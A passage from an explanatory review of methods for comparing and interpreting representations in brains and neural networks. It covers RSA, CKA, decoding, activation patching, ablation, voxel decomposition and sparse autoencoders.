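They trace the bias partly to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of each other. In the earlier button task, one network might have units for red circles and black squares, while another has units for red squares and black circles. Both could choose the correct button, but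 the distances between their representations of the stimuli would differ.

These biases also affect the noise ceiling. If two people compute the same feature in different ways, the differences between their tables lower the ceiling just as noise would. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature at all. Researchers do not know how strong the biases are in brains, but the networks show that the usual link between variance and importance can fail.

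### Replies and a common framework

Defenders of RSA agree that a single significant correlation proves little. Nili and colleagues call it "a very low bar", because many different models explain some of the variance in a brain region's distances. They recommend comparing many models with each other and with the noise ceiling. Such comparisons help against confounds only if the analyst includes the confound as a competing model. In the pixel experiments, a table of distances between pixel positions would have exposed the problem, but with natural photographs the analyst may not know which confounds to include.

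Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen argue that distances are useful because they leave out details such as each neuron's location and exact tuning, some of which vary at random between individuals. They do not recommend RSA for every question. They order the methods from those that keep the most information to those that keep the least, starting with maps of where neurons lie, followed by the responses of individual neurons, distances, and single decoders. They add that calling activity a representation also implies that later neurons use it, which researchers can test by manipulating the activity.

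They also show that RSA shares its mathematics with two other methods. Let U be a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each of P voxels or units. All three methods can be written in terms of:

G = UUᵀ/P

Each entry of G measures how far the voxels that respond to one stimulus also respond to another. The distances follow directly from it:

dᵢⱼ² = P · (Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ)

RSA compares distances between activity patterns, while *pattern component models* describe G, the second-moment matrix of the activity profiles. Fitting an encoding model with a ridge penalty, which penalizes the weights of all features equally, also tests a hypothesis about G.

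Rotating the units leaves G unchanged, so switching from RSA to either of the other two methods does not remove the ambiguity in a test of the whole model. Encoding models do have the advantage that their fitted weights show what each voxel responds to. Researchers would have to model the full distribution of the units' responses, which G describes only partly, to find out whether units generally align with features. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen consider this an important area for further work.

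### Centred kernel alignment

For artificial networks, the most common relative of RSA is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2019. In its linear form, the researcher subtracts each unit's mean over all inputs, then multiplies the activation vectors of every pair of inputs entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives a table A for one network and a table B for the other. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

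CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

It is 1 if the two codes differ only by a shift, a rotation and an overall scale, so the original and rotated codes for the four pictures would score 1. The two networks can have different numbers of units.

Superposition can lower this score even when two networks encode the same features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that for independent features with equal variance, RSA and linear CKA approach a value that depends only on how the feature directions overlap in each network. The paper's formula gives a CKA of only 0.82 between the orthogonal code and the three directions in a plane.

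The effect is much larger in heavily compressed codes. If two networks each store the same n features in m units along unrelated random directions, the expected score is about m/(m + n), or 0.09 for 1,000 features in 100 units. Similarly, two networks with 500 units that share only half of their 1,000 features would score about 0.17, so the pair with less in common would look more similar. Real networks may arrange their features in related ways, so the random case probably exaggerates the problem.

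### Alignment after removing superposition

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) studied two other measures: *soft matching*, which pairs individual units, and linear regression from one network to the other. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in another responds equally to that feature and two others, all independent, the two units correlate at only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

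Researchers trained pairs of toy models with 64 features from different random starting weights and found that the models arranged their shared features differently. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and compared the autoencoders' entries instead of the models' units. This sharply raised soft-matching scores for models with 16 or 32 units but lowered them for models with 8, perhaps because the two 8-unit models had few features in common.

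Results for image classifiers were also mixed. Soft-matching scores improved in deep layers but fell in an intermediate layer of ResNet50, one of the two architectures. Predicting the second network's units from the first network's autoencoder improved regression scores, but using autoencoders for both networks generally lowered them. The paper attributes this drop to reconstruction errors in both autoencoders.

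The same approach improved predictions of human brain activity. Replacing a network's units with autoencoder entries raised accuracy in predicting voxels in high-level visual cortex by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. These figures are for one person, and results for three others were similar.

The higher scores could have explanations other than superposition. Soft matching also gives a low score to two codes that differ only by a rotation, and an autoencoder could undo the rotation. Rotation doesn't affect regression, but the autoencoder's nonlinear step might raise regression scores for reasons unrelated to superposition. Longon and colleagues used autoencoders with random weights to control for the larger number of entries and their sparsity, but they acknowledge that a trained autoencoder may construct new features instead of recovering the network's own.

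### Whether large models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of different models become more alike as the models improve, even between vision and language models. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Several groups have since tested how much this convergence depends on the measure of similarity.

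In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two purely statistical reasons why larger models can look more similar. The first is that they are wider. With a limited number of inputs, CKA is above zero even for unrelated activity. For unrelated networks that each have d independent units of equal variance, CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.09 for networks of 100 units and 0.8 for networks of 4,000.

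The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test that shuffles the inputs of one model and repeats any search over layers after each shuffle. Scores below a chosen threshold, such as the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, count as zero.

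After this correction, the convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Vision and language models still agreed when compared by *mutual nearest neighbours*, the share of each input's k closest inputs that two models have in common. Chance agreement on this measure is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, regardless of the models' width, so it is 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. The distances to these neighbours did not converge, so the models agree about which inputs are close to each other but not about how close they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the overlap between neighbours still grows with model size after calibration, while most of the growth in CKA disappears.

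Shuffling the inputs tests whether two models are related at all, but it doesn't test whether training made them similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared trained language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters with randomly initialised ones. The untrained models had a CKA of 0.864, and the trained models had a CKA of 0.612. Much of the similarity could come from the shared architecture, and by this measure training made the models less alike. As with the randomised BERT, a high score for trained models is hard to interpret without the score for untrained ones.

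*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that architecture mattered. Three models that process text from left to right had higher CKA with each other than with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, but mutual nearest neighbours did not separate the two groups. Four models provide only limited evidence, but this is another case in which the conclusion depends on the measure.

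The choice of inputs also affects how similar models look. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activity depends on the test data as well as the model, and that there is no consensus on what models are converging to. If the inputs differ mainly in a few simple features that every model learns, the models may look alike even if they represent harder features differently. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why very different network architectures match brain activity about equally well.

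## Decodable, usable and used information

A brain or network can contain information that it never uses. Decoding accuracy and representational geometry both describe the activity itself, so neither shows whether later stages depend on the property an analyst has found.

### The decoder's dictum

The "decoder's dictum" that Ritchie and colleagues reject takes successful decoding as strong evidence that a pattern represents the decoded information. By "represents", they mean that a state carries the information and plays a role in the system because it does. They reconstruct the argument for the dictum in five steps:

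1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them.
2. If a population of neurons represents something, there must be a way to decode it, because other neurons have to do so.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
4. A linear classifier resembles the brain's own decoding closely enough to stand in for it.
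5. Successful linear decoding is therefore good evidence that the activity represents the decoded information.

Ritchie and colleagues treat the first two steps as uncontroversial, accept the third for the sake of argument, and object to the fourth. Researchers already reject the dictum for nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, because they exploit any difference that separates the conditions. A neuron may compute some weighted sum of its inputs, but that does not mean any neuron computes the sum the classifier found.

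Suppose 100 voxels have independent noise, and each voxel's mean response differs between two conditions by 0.2 standard deviations of that noise. A classifier that gives every voxel an equal weight with the correct sign is right on 84% of trials. If the weights have the correct signs but random sizes between 0 and 1, it is still right on about 81%. Many different weighted sums are almost equally accurate, so accuracy does not reveal which of them the brain computes, if any. Classifiers trained on fMRI data are even less direct evidence about the brain's computation, because neurons receive signals from other neurons, not from voxels.

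### Three replies and a proposed repair

Ritchie and colleagues cite studies and reviews by leading researchers to answer the objection that no working scientist believes the dictum. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), for instance, call a property "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of neural activity can recover it. Not every decoding study relies on the dictum, however. Some researchers decode activity in visual cortex only to find out whether attention or expectation changes early processing, which does not require a claim about what the region represents.

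Another reply is to apply the dictum only to the regions where decoding works best. This fails for the direction of motion, which one study decoded with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. The restriction also suggests that a region with poor decoding lacks the information, but the face patches of macaques are a counterexample.

The third reply is that if decoded information predicts behaviour, the brain must be using it. Ritchie and colleagues agree that predicting behaviour is better evidence of use, but a region may carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone perceives a visual illusion because early processing influences the later stages that determine the response.

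They propose connecting activity to behaviour through a psychological model. Psychologists have long used people's judgements of similarity to arrange stimuli as points in a space, where the distances predict choices and reaction times. If the activity patterns form a similar space, the same model should predict behaviour from them. Two studies by Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues tested this with categories of objects. The model predicts faster responses to clear-cut cases, and people did respond faster to objects whose activity patterns lay further from a classifier's boundary.

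Such a match is harder to get by accident than high accuracy, because the model must predict graded differences between stimuli, but it is still a correlation. If one region drives behaviour and a second receives a copy of its activity, distances in both will predict reaction times equally well. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* describes this situation and compares the second region to a medical biomarker, which can indicate a disease without causing it. Ritchie and colleagues themselves say that the existing results are not enough to draw conclusions about representation.

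### Information, usefulness, format and use

Part of the dispute is about what "represent" means. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. They distinguish four properties that an internal state may have:

- It *carries information* if it depends statistically on something in the world.
- It is *useful* if that information is relevant to the system's goals.
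- It has a *usable format* if later stages could extract the information.
- It is *used* if it affects later processing or behaviour.

The following cases, most of them from their paper, separate each property from the next.

| A state may | Without | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carry information | Being useful | A rat looking for food in a maze has activity that reflects the texture of the walls |
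| Be useful | Having a usable format | The retina's activity contains the identity of an object, but only after much more processing can the brain act on it |
| Have a usable format | Being used | A person judges which way a field of dots is moving overall, and activity that reflects one cluster of dots has no effect on the judgement |

Whether information is useful depends on what the animal can do. Wall texture, for example, becomes useful if the rat can escape by climbing. Whether a format is usable depends on the reader, just as an encrypted file is readable only with the key. To find out whether a state is used, researchers usually have to change it. Interventions in area MT, for example, alter monkeys' decisions about the direction of moving dots. This effect is much better evidence that the brain uses MT to judge motion than a comparison of decoding accuracies, which would have favoured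 V1.

A system can also use a state without anyone knowing what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain structure, responds to small moving dark spots and triggers the frog's attempts to catch prey. They still disagree about what this activity represents and in what format.

Baker and colleagues group existing research into three levels, which treat representations as information, as usable information or as used information. They do not consider any level more correct than the others. An engineer who wants to control a robotic arm from brain activity mainly needs usable information, whether or not the brain uses it. The broadest definition, representation as information, has odd consequences. A person's heart rate would represent their excitement, and no brain state could misrepresent anything. If a brain area responds to faces and also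 to electrical sockets that look like faces, it would correctly represent "face or socket". Calling the response to a socket an error requires an assumption about what the area is for.

People can also make errors by misusing accurate information. Someone who puts on prism glasses, which shift the visual image, will at first reach to the wrong side of an object. The visual system still contains precise information about the object's location, so a decoder trained on this person's brain activity could recover that location even when the person misses the object.

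Under the broadest definition of "represent", the decoder's dictum is true but uninformative, since decodable information is information by definition. The dictum is a substantive claim only if "represent" implies that the information is used, and decoding alone does not support that claim.

### Correct and incorrect trials

One way to look for evidence that the brain uses decodable information, without intervening, is to compare trials on which people succeed with trials on which they fail. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) made this comparison in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, using a task in which people judged the shapes of objects. They could decode shape category from both retinotopic cortex, which maps the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex (LOC), which responds to objects.

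| | Category decodable overall | Pattern stronger on correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Retinotopic cortex | Yes | No |
| LOC | Yes | Yes |

In LOC, the category was decodable on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out only some patterns during the task.

The result for LOC is consistent with weak patterns there causing errors, but a lapse of attention could produce the same result by weakening the LOC pattern and separately causing a wrong answer. Information in retinotopic cortex may still be used in the task, even though the patterns there were the same on correct and incorrect trials. If errors arise in later processing, the activity of the retina might also be the same on both kinds of trial, yet nobody could do the task without it. Equal patterns therefore suggest that a region does not limit performance, but not that its information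 goes unused.

Weiskopf cites a later study with a similar result. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) could decode whether an object was animate throughout the ventral visual stream, which includes the areas involved in recognising objects. But activity in only some of these areas was related to how quickly people categorised the objects.

### Stimulating face-selective cortex

The 2001 exclusion test showed that face-preferring cortex carries some information about other objects. Electrical stimulation can help test whether the brain uses that information. When surgeons have implanted electrodes in a patient for clinical reasons, researchers can stimulate a site and ask the patient what changes.

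Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, distorted one patient's perception of faces by stimulating face-selective sites. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, stimulated another patient who was looking at various objects. Stimulating the fusiform face area (FFA) made the patient see an illusory face, whatever the object, and stimulating nearby sites that responded more strongly to colour produced illusory rainbows. During both illusions, the patient reported that the object itself had not changed. Discover's *Facephenes* points out that the first patient had not reported illusory faces and that the reason for the difference is unclear.

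Schalk and colleagues concluded that some cortical regions are causally involved in only one mental process, and warned against assuming that decodable information affects behaviour. The warning is well founded, but one patient's reports are not enough to support the conclusion. The patient may have missed small changes in how the object looked. Even if its appearance did not change, other parts of the cortex could have kept it stable, since they carry enough information to identify most objects without the FFA. In that case, the brain might normally use the FFA's information about objects without depending on it.

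Results from monkeys are less clear-cut. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (2017) reports that stimulating face patches strongly distorted the perception of faces and had no effect on many other objects, but did affect some, including cartoon houses and apples, which have a similar shape to faces. According to Neuroscience News' *Altered Perceptions*, the stimulated patch did not respond to some of the objects whose appearance changed. A patch further back in the temporal lobe, which probably handles an earlier stage of face processing, did respond to them. The effect could therefore have spread through connections between the patches, so it does not establish that the stimulated patch itself normally contributes to seeing those objects.

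Switching a region off avoids adding artificial activity. Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, inactivated a face patch in monkeys. The animals became worse at detecting faces but could still detect bodies and other objects. This supports a specialised role for the patch in face detection, although the patch could also help detect other objects if a redundant source of information again made up for its loss.

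A selective response does not guarantee a causal effect either. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) describes a patient with three face-selective sites. Stimulating one of them distorted the faces the patient saw, and produced the impression of a face when the patient's eyes were closed. Stimulating the other two, a centimetre away, had no noticeable effect.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the brain uses face-selective cortex to perceive faces. They provide little evidence that it uses the information there about shoes or chairs, but they do not test this directly. A direct test would impose the activity pattern for a shoe while the person looked at a chair. Stimulation through a few electrodes is much too coarse for that, but researchers can set every unit in an artificial network to any value.

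### Erasing a decoded property

If a network uses a property, removing that property from its activity should change the output. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested this on the language model BERT with a method they called *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the probe's direction w from every activation vector h:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

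They repeated these two steps until a new linear probe could no longer find the property, then measured how well BERT predicted missing words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy at decoding a property did not correlate with how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions, so probing was a poor guide to what the model used.

The earlier example with "cat" and "happy" shows why the removal takes several rounds and how it can also erase other features. The features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the best probe for "cat" has weights (1, −0.75). Removing this direction leaves a single value, 0.6 × cat + happy. If each feature is present in half of the texts, independently of the other, a new probe can still detect "cat" from this value with 75% accuracy. A second round removes the value, and all information about "happy"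 is lost too. If the output then changes, the researcher cannot tell which feature was responsible. Removing random directions controls for the amount of activity lost, but not for the loss of an overlapping feature.

Removing the mean difference, (1, 0), would have erased "cat" in one step and left "happy" readable. So the distinction between a probe's weights and a feature's direction matters for erasure as well as for steering.

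Linear erasure can also remove too little. In the button task, the average response of the colour and shape neurons is the same for both buttons, so there is no mean difference to remove, but the next layer can still compute the correct button. An unchanged output after linear erasure is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a property, unless the researcher has also ruled out nonlinear traces of it.

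### Patching along a direction

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher changes only the component along v:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

If v carries the feature "the sentence is in French", patching from a French sentence into an English one should make the model continue in French and change nothing else. Patching is a more specific test than erasure because it predicts a particular new output.

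Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that a patch can produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. A network with three units is enough to show how. Its input is a number x, and its activity and output are:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the network computes it from unit 3. Unit 1 varies with x but does not affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher patches the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines units 1 and 2, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

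| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, only unit 1 patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, only unit 2 patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, only unit 3 patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Patching along v has exactly the predicted effect, although neither unit contributes to the normal output. The patch copies information about x from unit 1 to unit 2, which passes it to the output. Such misleading results are most likely when researchers find v by training it to produce the desired output, because training can select any direction that works, even one that relies on a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

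In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in real language models to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. If they are right, the problem may be less common than the original paper suggested, but the three-unit case still shows that a patch can succeed even when the network doesn't normally use the patched direction.

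Researchers can check for this problem in a neural network because they can record every unit's activity. In the example, patching units 1 and 2 separately has no effect, and unit 2 has the value 2 after the patch but never on a normal input. Researchers who stimulate the brain can rarely make either check. An illusory face seen during stimulation might also depend on activity that never occurs naturally.

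### Redundant pathways

*Ablation* removes a component of a network, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. The network may use a component even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged, because another component may do the same job. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, later layers often compensated, which they called the *hydra effect*.

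Consider three networks with two units each, all of which should output 1 when a feature f is 1. In the first, both units equal f and the output is the larger of the two. In the second, unit 1 equals f, and unit 2 becomes active only if unit 1 fails to respond. In the third, both units equal f, but the output depends only on unit 1. The table gives the output when f is 1.

| Ablated | Either unit is enough | Unit 2 is a backup | Unit 2 is an unused copy |
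|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating unit 2 alone does not change the output of any of the three networks, even though unit 2 is a copy that the output ignores only in the third. Ablating each unit separately would suggest that the first two networks use neither unit. Ablating every combination of units would distinguish the first two networks from the third, but not from each other. To tell the first two apart, the researcher has to record unit 2 while unit 1 is ablated, because unit 2 stays at 1 in the first network and rises from 0 to 1 in the second.

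Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical, because a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about which components might replace each other.

A changed output is ambiguous too. Suppose a unit has the value 5 on every input and the next layer relies on that constant. Setting the unit to zero could ruin the output, even though the unit carries no information. Setting it to its average value instead avoids this particular mistake.

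*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the main problem for causal methods as *overdetermination*, the existence of several sufficient pathways, and proposes more targeted interventions as a remedy. It also cites Sutter and colleagues (2025), in which methods for matching a network to a causal model produced explanations even for random networks, so interventions need null models as much as probes do.

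### Six levels of claim

In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim that researchers make about a feature.

| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activity than without it |
| Accessibility | A stated class of decoders recovers the feature to a stated accuracy |
| Identification | The researcher has recovered the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale |
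| Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activity without changing the model's behaviour |
| Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes that it was not fitted to |

A claim at one level does not always imply the claims at all earlier levels. A researcher may recover a feature accurately without identifying its direction, as when several probes are equally accurate. Functional substitution does not guarantee a correct explanation either. In the three-unit network, replacing (x, 0, x) with (0, x/2, 0) leaves every output unchanged but sends the information through unit 2, which the network never uses.

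Decoding supports claims that information is represented and that it is accessible. The activation oracles of 2025 did better than an untrained verbalizer on questions about invented people, which is evidence of representation but not of accessibility, because most answers were wrong. The linear probes in *AxBench* (2025) detected concepts reliably enough to support the claim that those concepts are accessible to a linear classifier. Williams and colleagues compared correct and incorrect trials, which relates the decoded information to behaviour but does not show that it is causally deployed, because they did not change the activity.

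Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, so a high score on those tests is not evidence that a sparse autoencoder's directions belong to the network.

Erasure, patching, steering and stimulation can provide evidence that a brain or model uses information, but only if the researcher checks the pathway from the intervention to its effect. Stimulating the FFA can make people see illusory faces, but how it does so is largely unknown. Steering in *AxBench* changed a model's output but did not show that the model normally uses the same direction. Causal claims can also fail when researchers test them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, studies from 2026 found that the hidden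 intermediate steps of some reasoning models often did not cause the models' answers, although researchers had thought they did.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest claim to establish, and two studies from 2026 show how explanations can fall short of it. Patching experiments had supported a causal role for the weekday circle in some tasks. Gupta and colleagues tested the further suggestion that the circle represents continuous time, and its predictions failed.

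In the other study, natural language autoencoders and similar tools did not help an AI agent predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Yet editing such an autoencoder's descriptions had sometimes changed a model's output as intended. This kind of tool can therefore support a causal claim about one behaviour without helping to predict others.

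## Finding features that nobody named in advance

A decoder can only test for a property that the researcher has named and labelled. If nobody labels lines of verse by their rhyme, researchers can't use a decoder to test whether a layer encodes rhyme. A *decomposition* needs no labels. Researchers use it to find a set of components that add up to the recorded activity, then work out what each component responds to. However, many sets of components can add up to the same activity, so the result depends on the assumptions used to choose between them.

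### Six components of auditory cortex

Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, played 165 everyday sounds to ten people in a scanner. The sounds included a flushing toilet, a barking dog and a pop song. As van Dyck and colleagues later did for visual cortex, the researchers split the table of responses into two smaller ones, here with a row of X for each sound and a column for each of 11,065 voxels:

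X ≈ R × W

Each column of R is a component, with one response to each of the 165 sounds. The matching row of W gives that component's weight in every voxel. The analysis used neither sound categories nor voxel positions.

Six components explained more than 80% of the variance that recurred between scans, and adding more did not improve predictions of held-out data.

| Component | Strongest response | Location |
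|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low frequencies | Low-frequency part of primary auditory cortex |
| 2 | High frequencies | High-frequency part of primary auditory cortex |
| 3 | Rapid changes over time | In front, near the border of primary auditory cortex |
| 4 | Sounds with a pitch | Behind, near the border of primary auditory cortex |
| 5 | Speech | To the side of primary auditory cortex |
| 6 | Music | In front of and behind primary auditory cortex |

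Of the 30 sounds that produced the strongest response in component 6, listeners classified 28 as music. The other two were wind chimes and a ringtone. All the participants were native English speakers, but component 5 responded to foreign speech at least as strongly as to English. It therefore seems to reflect the sound of speech more than its meaning.

Individual voxels showed only a weak preference for music. This can happen if every voxel in the area mixes a component that responds only to music with one that responds equally to all sounds. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, for example, each voxel's response is 1 to music and 0.7 to other sounds. A voxel-wise test then finds only a slight preference, even though one component is perfectly selective.

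### The assumption that makes the components unique

Let m be a component that responds only to music and s one that responds only to speech. A voxel with weight a on m and weight b on s has the response:

a·m + b·s = ½(a + b)·(m + s) + ½(a − b)·(m − s)

The components m + s and m − s therefore fit the data exactly as well as m and s do, although neither the sum nor the difference is selective for one category.

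Norman-Haignere and colleagues chose between such solutions by assuming that each component's weights are far from normally distributed across voxels. Adding independent quantities usually brings their distribution closer to normal, so mixtures of components should have more normal weights than the components themselves. Suppose that components m and s have weights a and b, which are each 1 in a tenth of the voxels and 0 elsewhere, independently. *Excess kurtosis*, which is 0 for a normal distribution, is then 5.1 for a and for b, but 2.6 for a + b and a − b. An algorithm that selects the least normal weights will therefore choose m and s.

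This criterion could not separate the components if the weights were normally distributed. It could also fail for two groups of neurons whose weights rise and fall together across voxels. Two algorithms with different measures of non-normality produced very similar components, but both rely on the same basic assumption, so their agreement only partly tests it. The components were also in similar locations across people, which is better support because the algorithms had no information about location.

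### Checking the components with electrodes

Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022), in *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, played the same sounds to 15 patients who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for clinical reasons, and analysed the 272 electrodes that responded reliably. For the decomposition, this time they assumed that responses are never negative, that each component is active only some of the time and only in some electrodes, and that activity changes smoothly.

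The method produced ten reliable components. Two were selective for speech and one for music, although the music component also responded moderately to speech, perhaps because the method had not fully separated the two responses. A fourth component responded almost only to music with singing. Its response to singing was larger than the sum of its responses to speech and instrumental music, so a simple mixture of speech and music selectivity could not explain it.

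A decomposition might create selectivity that no part of the brain has, so the researchers also looked for selective electrodes without using components, and checked them on data they had not used to select them. They found 173 electrodes selective for speech, 11 for music and 7 for song. Every music and song electrode kept its preference in the new data. The music electrodes came from only four patients and the song electrodes from only three, but they are good evidence that the selectivity is real.

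The electrode components could predict more than 95% of the explainable variance in the speech and music components from 2015, but the fMRI components could not predict the song component. Decomposition can separate signals that are mixed within a voxel, though the recording still limits how fine the components can be.

A decomposition can also miss a feature that is present. When the researchers left out the three patients with song-selective electrodes, the decomposition no longer found a song component. But a weighted sum of the remaining electrodes, trained with labels, could still detect singing. A decoder can therefore find a feature that a decomposition misses, but only if someone has thought to look for it.

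Not all electrode studies emphasise selectivity. *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* reports that in most regions, every patient examined there had high-frequency responses shared between speech and music, although it included regions with data from as few as two of the 18 patients. The scoring partly explains the difference. A region counted as shared if it contained both speech-selective and music-selective sites, so two separate populations in one region would count as sharing.

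In 2022, Khosla and colleagues applied a similar decomposition to visual cortex and found a component selective for food, as well as the expected ones for categories such as faces and places. Few researchers had looked for a food-selective response, so this is a good example of what decomposition can add to hypothesis testing.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies the same idea to an artificial network, but it looks for more features than the layer has units. It works as follows:

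1. The researcher records a layer's activation vector h for each word in a large collection of text.
2. An *encoder* turns h into a longer list of entries, zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ). Most of these should be zero.
3. A *decoder* rebuilds the vector by adding up learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its entry: ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + … + z_n d_n.
4. Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the constants bᵢ and c, and the directions dᵢ to reduce the loss.
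5. The researcher reads the texts with the highest values of each entry and tries to describe what they have in common.

In the standard version, the loss is:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every entry and doubling the length of every direction.

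With the earlier directions for "cat" (1, 0), "happy" (0.6, 0.8) and "rainy" (0, 1), the activation vector (0.6, 0.8) could come from "happy" alone, with a total of 1, or from 0.6 of "cat" and 0.8 of "rainy", with a total of 1.4. Both rebuild the vector exactly, but the penalty is lower for "happy" alone. The encoder can detect "happy" with the rule max(0, 2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ − 2.5), which gives 1 for "happy" and 0 for "cat" or "rainy" alone.

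The penalty can also favour the wrong answer. If "cat" and "rainy" are both present, the vector is (1, 1) and their total is 2. But 1.25 of "happy" and 0.25 of "cat" give the same vector with a total of only 1.5. An autoencoder is therefore most reliable when few features are active at once and their directions overlap little, as in the theory of compressed sensing.

| | Voxel decomposition of 2015 | Sparse autoencoder |
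|---|---|---|
| Activity to rebuild | 11,065 voxels, 165 sounds | One layer, often many millions of words |
| Number of components | Six, far fewer than the voxels | Usually many more than the units |
| Main assumption | Weights are far from normal across voxels | Few features are active for each input |
| Source of the mixing | Mostly the scanner | The network |

### What sparse autoencoders recover

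Researchers used sparse codes to interpret word vectors before they applied them to language models. Klindt and colleagues describe a test in which people picked out the word that did not belong among the top words for an entry in the vector. In work by Murphy and colleagues (2012), people succeeded 92% of the time with sparse codes and 46% of the time with a standard decomposition. The two methods predicted people's behaviour and brain activity about equally well, so the sparse code was not easier to read because it contained more of the relevant information.

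In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that single units are the wrong parts of a language model to study, because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer model and found features that were much easier to describe than single units. Later studies applied the method to large models.

One of the best results is the circular representation of the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found with an autoencoder without specifying days in advance. Their intervention in Mistral 7B gave separate evidence that the model could use this feature.

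### Tests that tempered the early claims

Autoencoders find apparently interpretable features even in random networks, where a feature that responds to "dog" may simply reflect the text. A readable list of features therefore does not show that the network learned them. Common summary scores often fail to distinguish the features found in random networks from those that training produced. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score over all the features does not identify which ones.

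Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random dictionaries may have scored highly because the encoder can still learn when to activate each entry. The inputs that activate an entry may then look coherent even if the network does not use that entry's direction.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that used autoencoder entries with ordinary probes, including in conditions where autoencoders might be expected to help, such as scarce or incorrect labels. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage.

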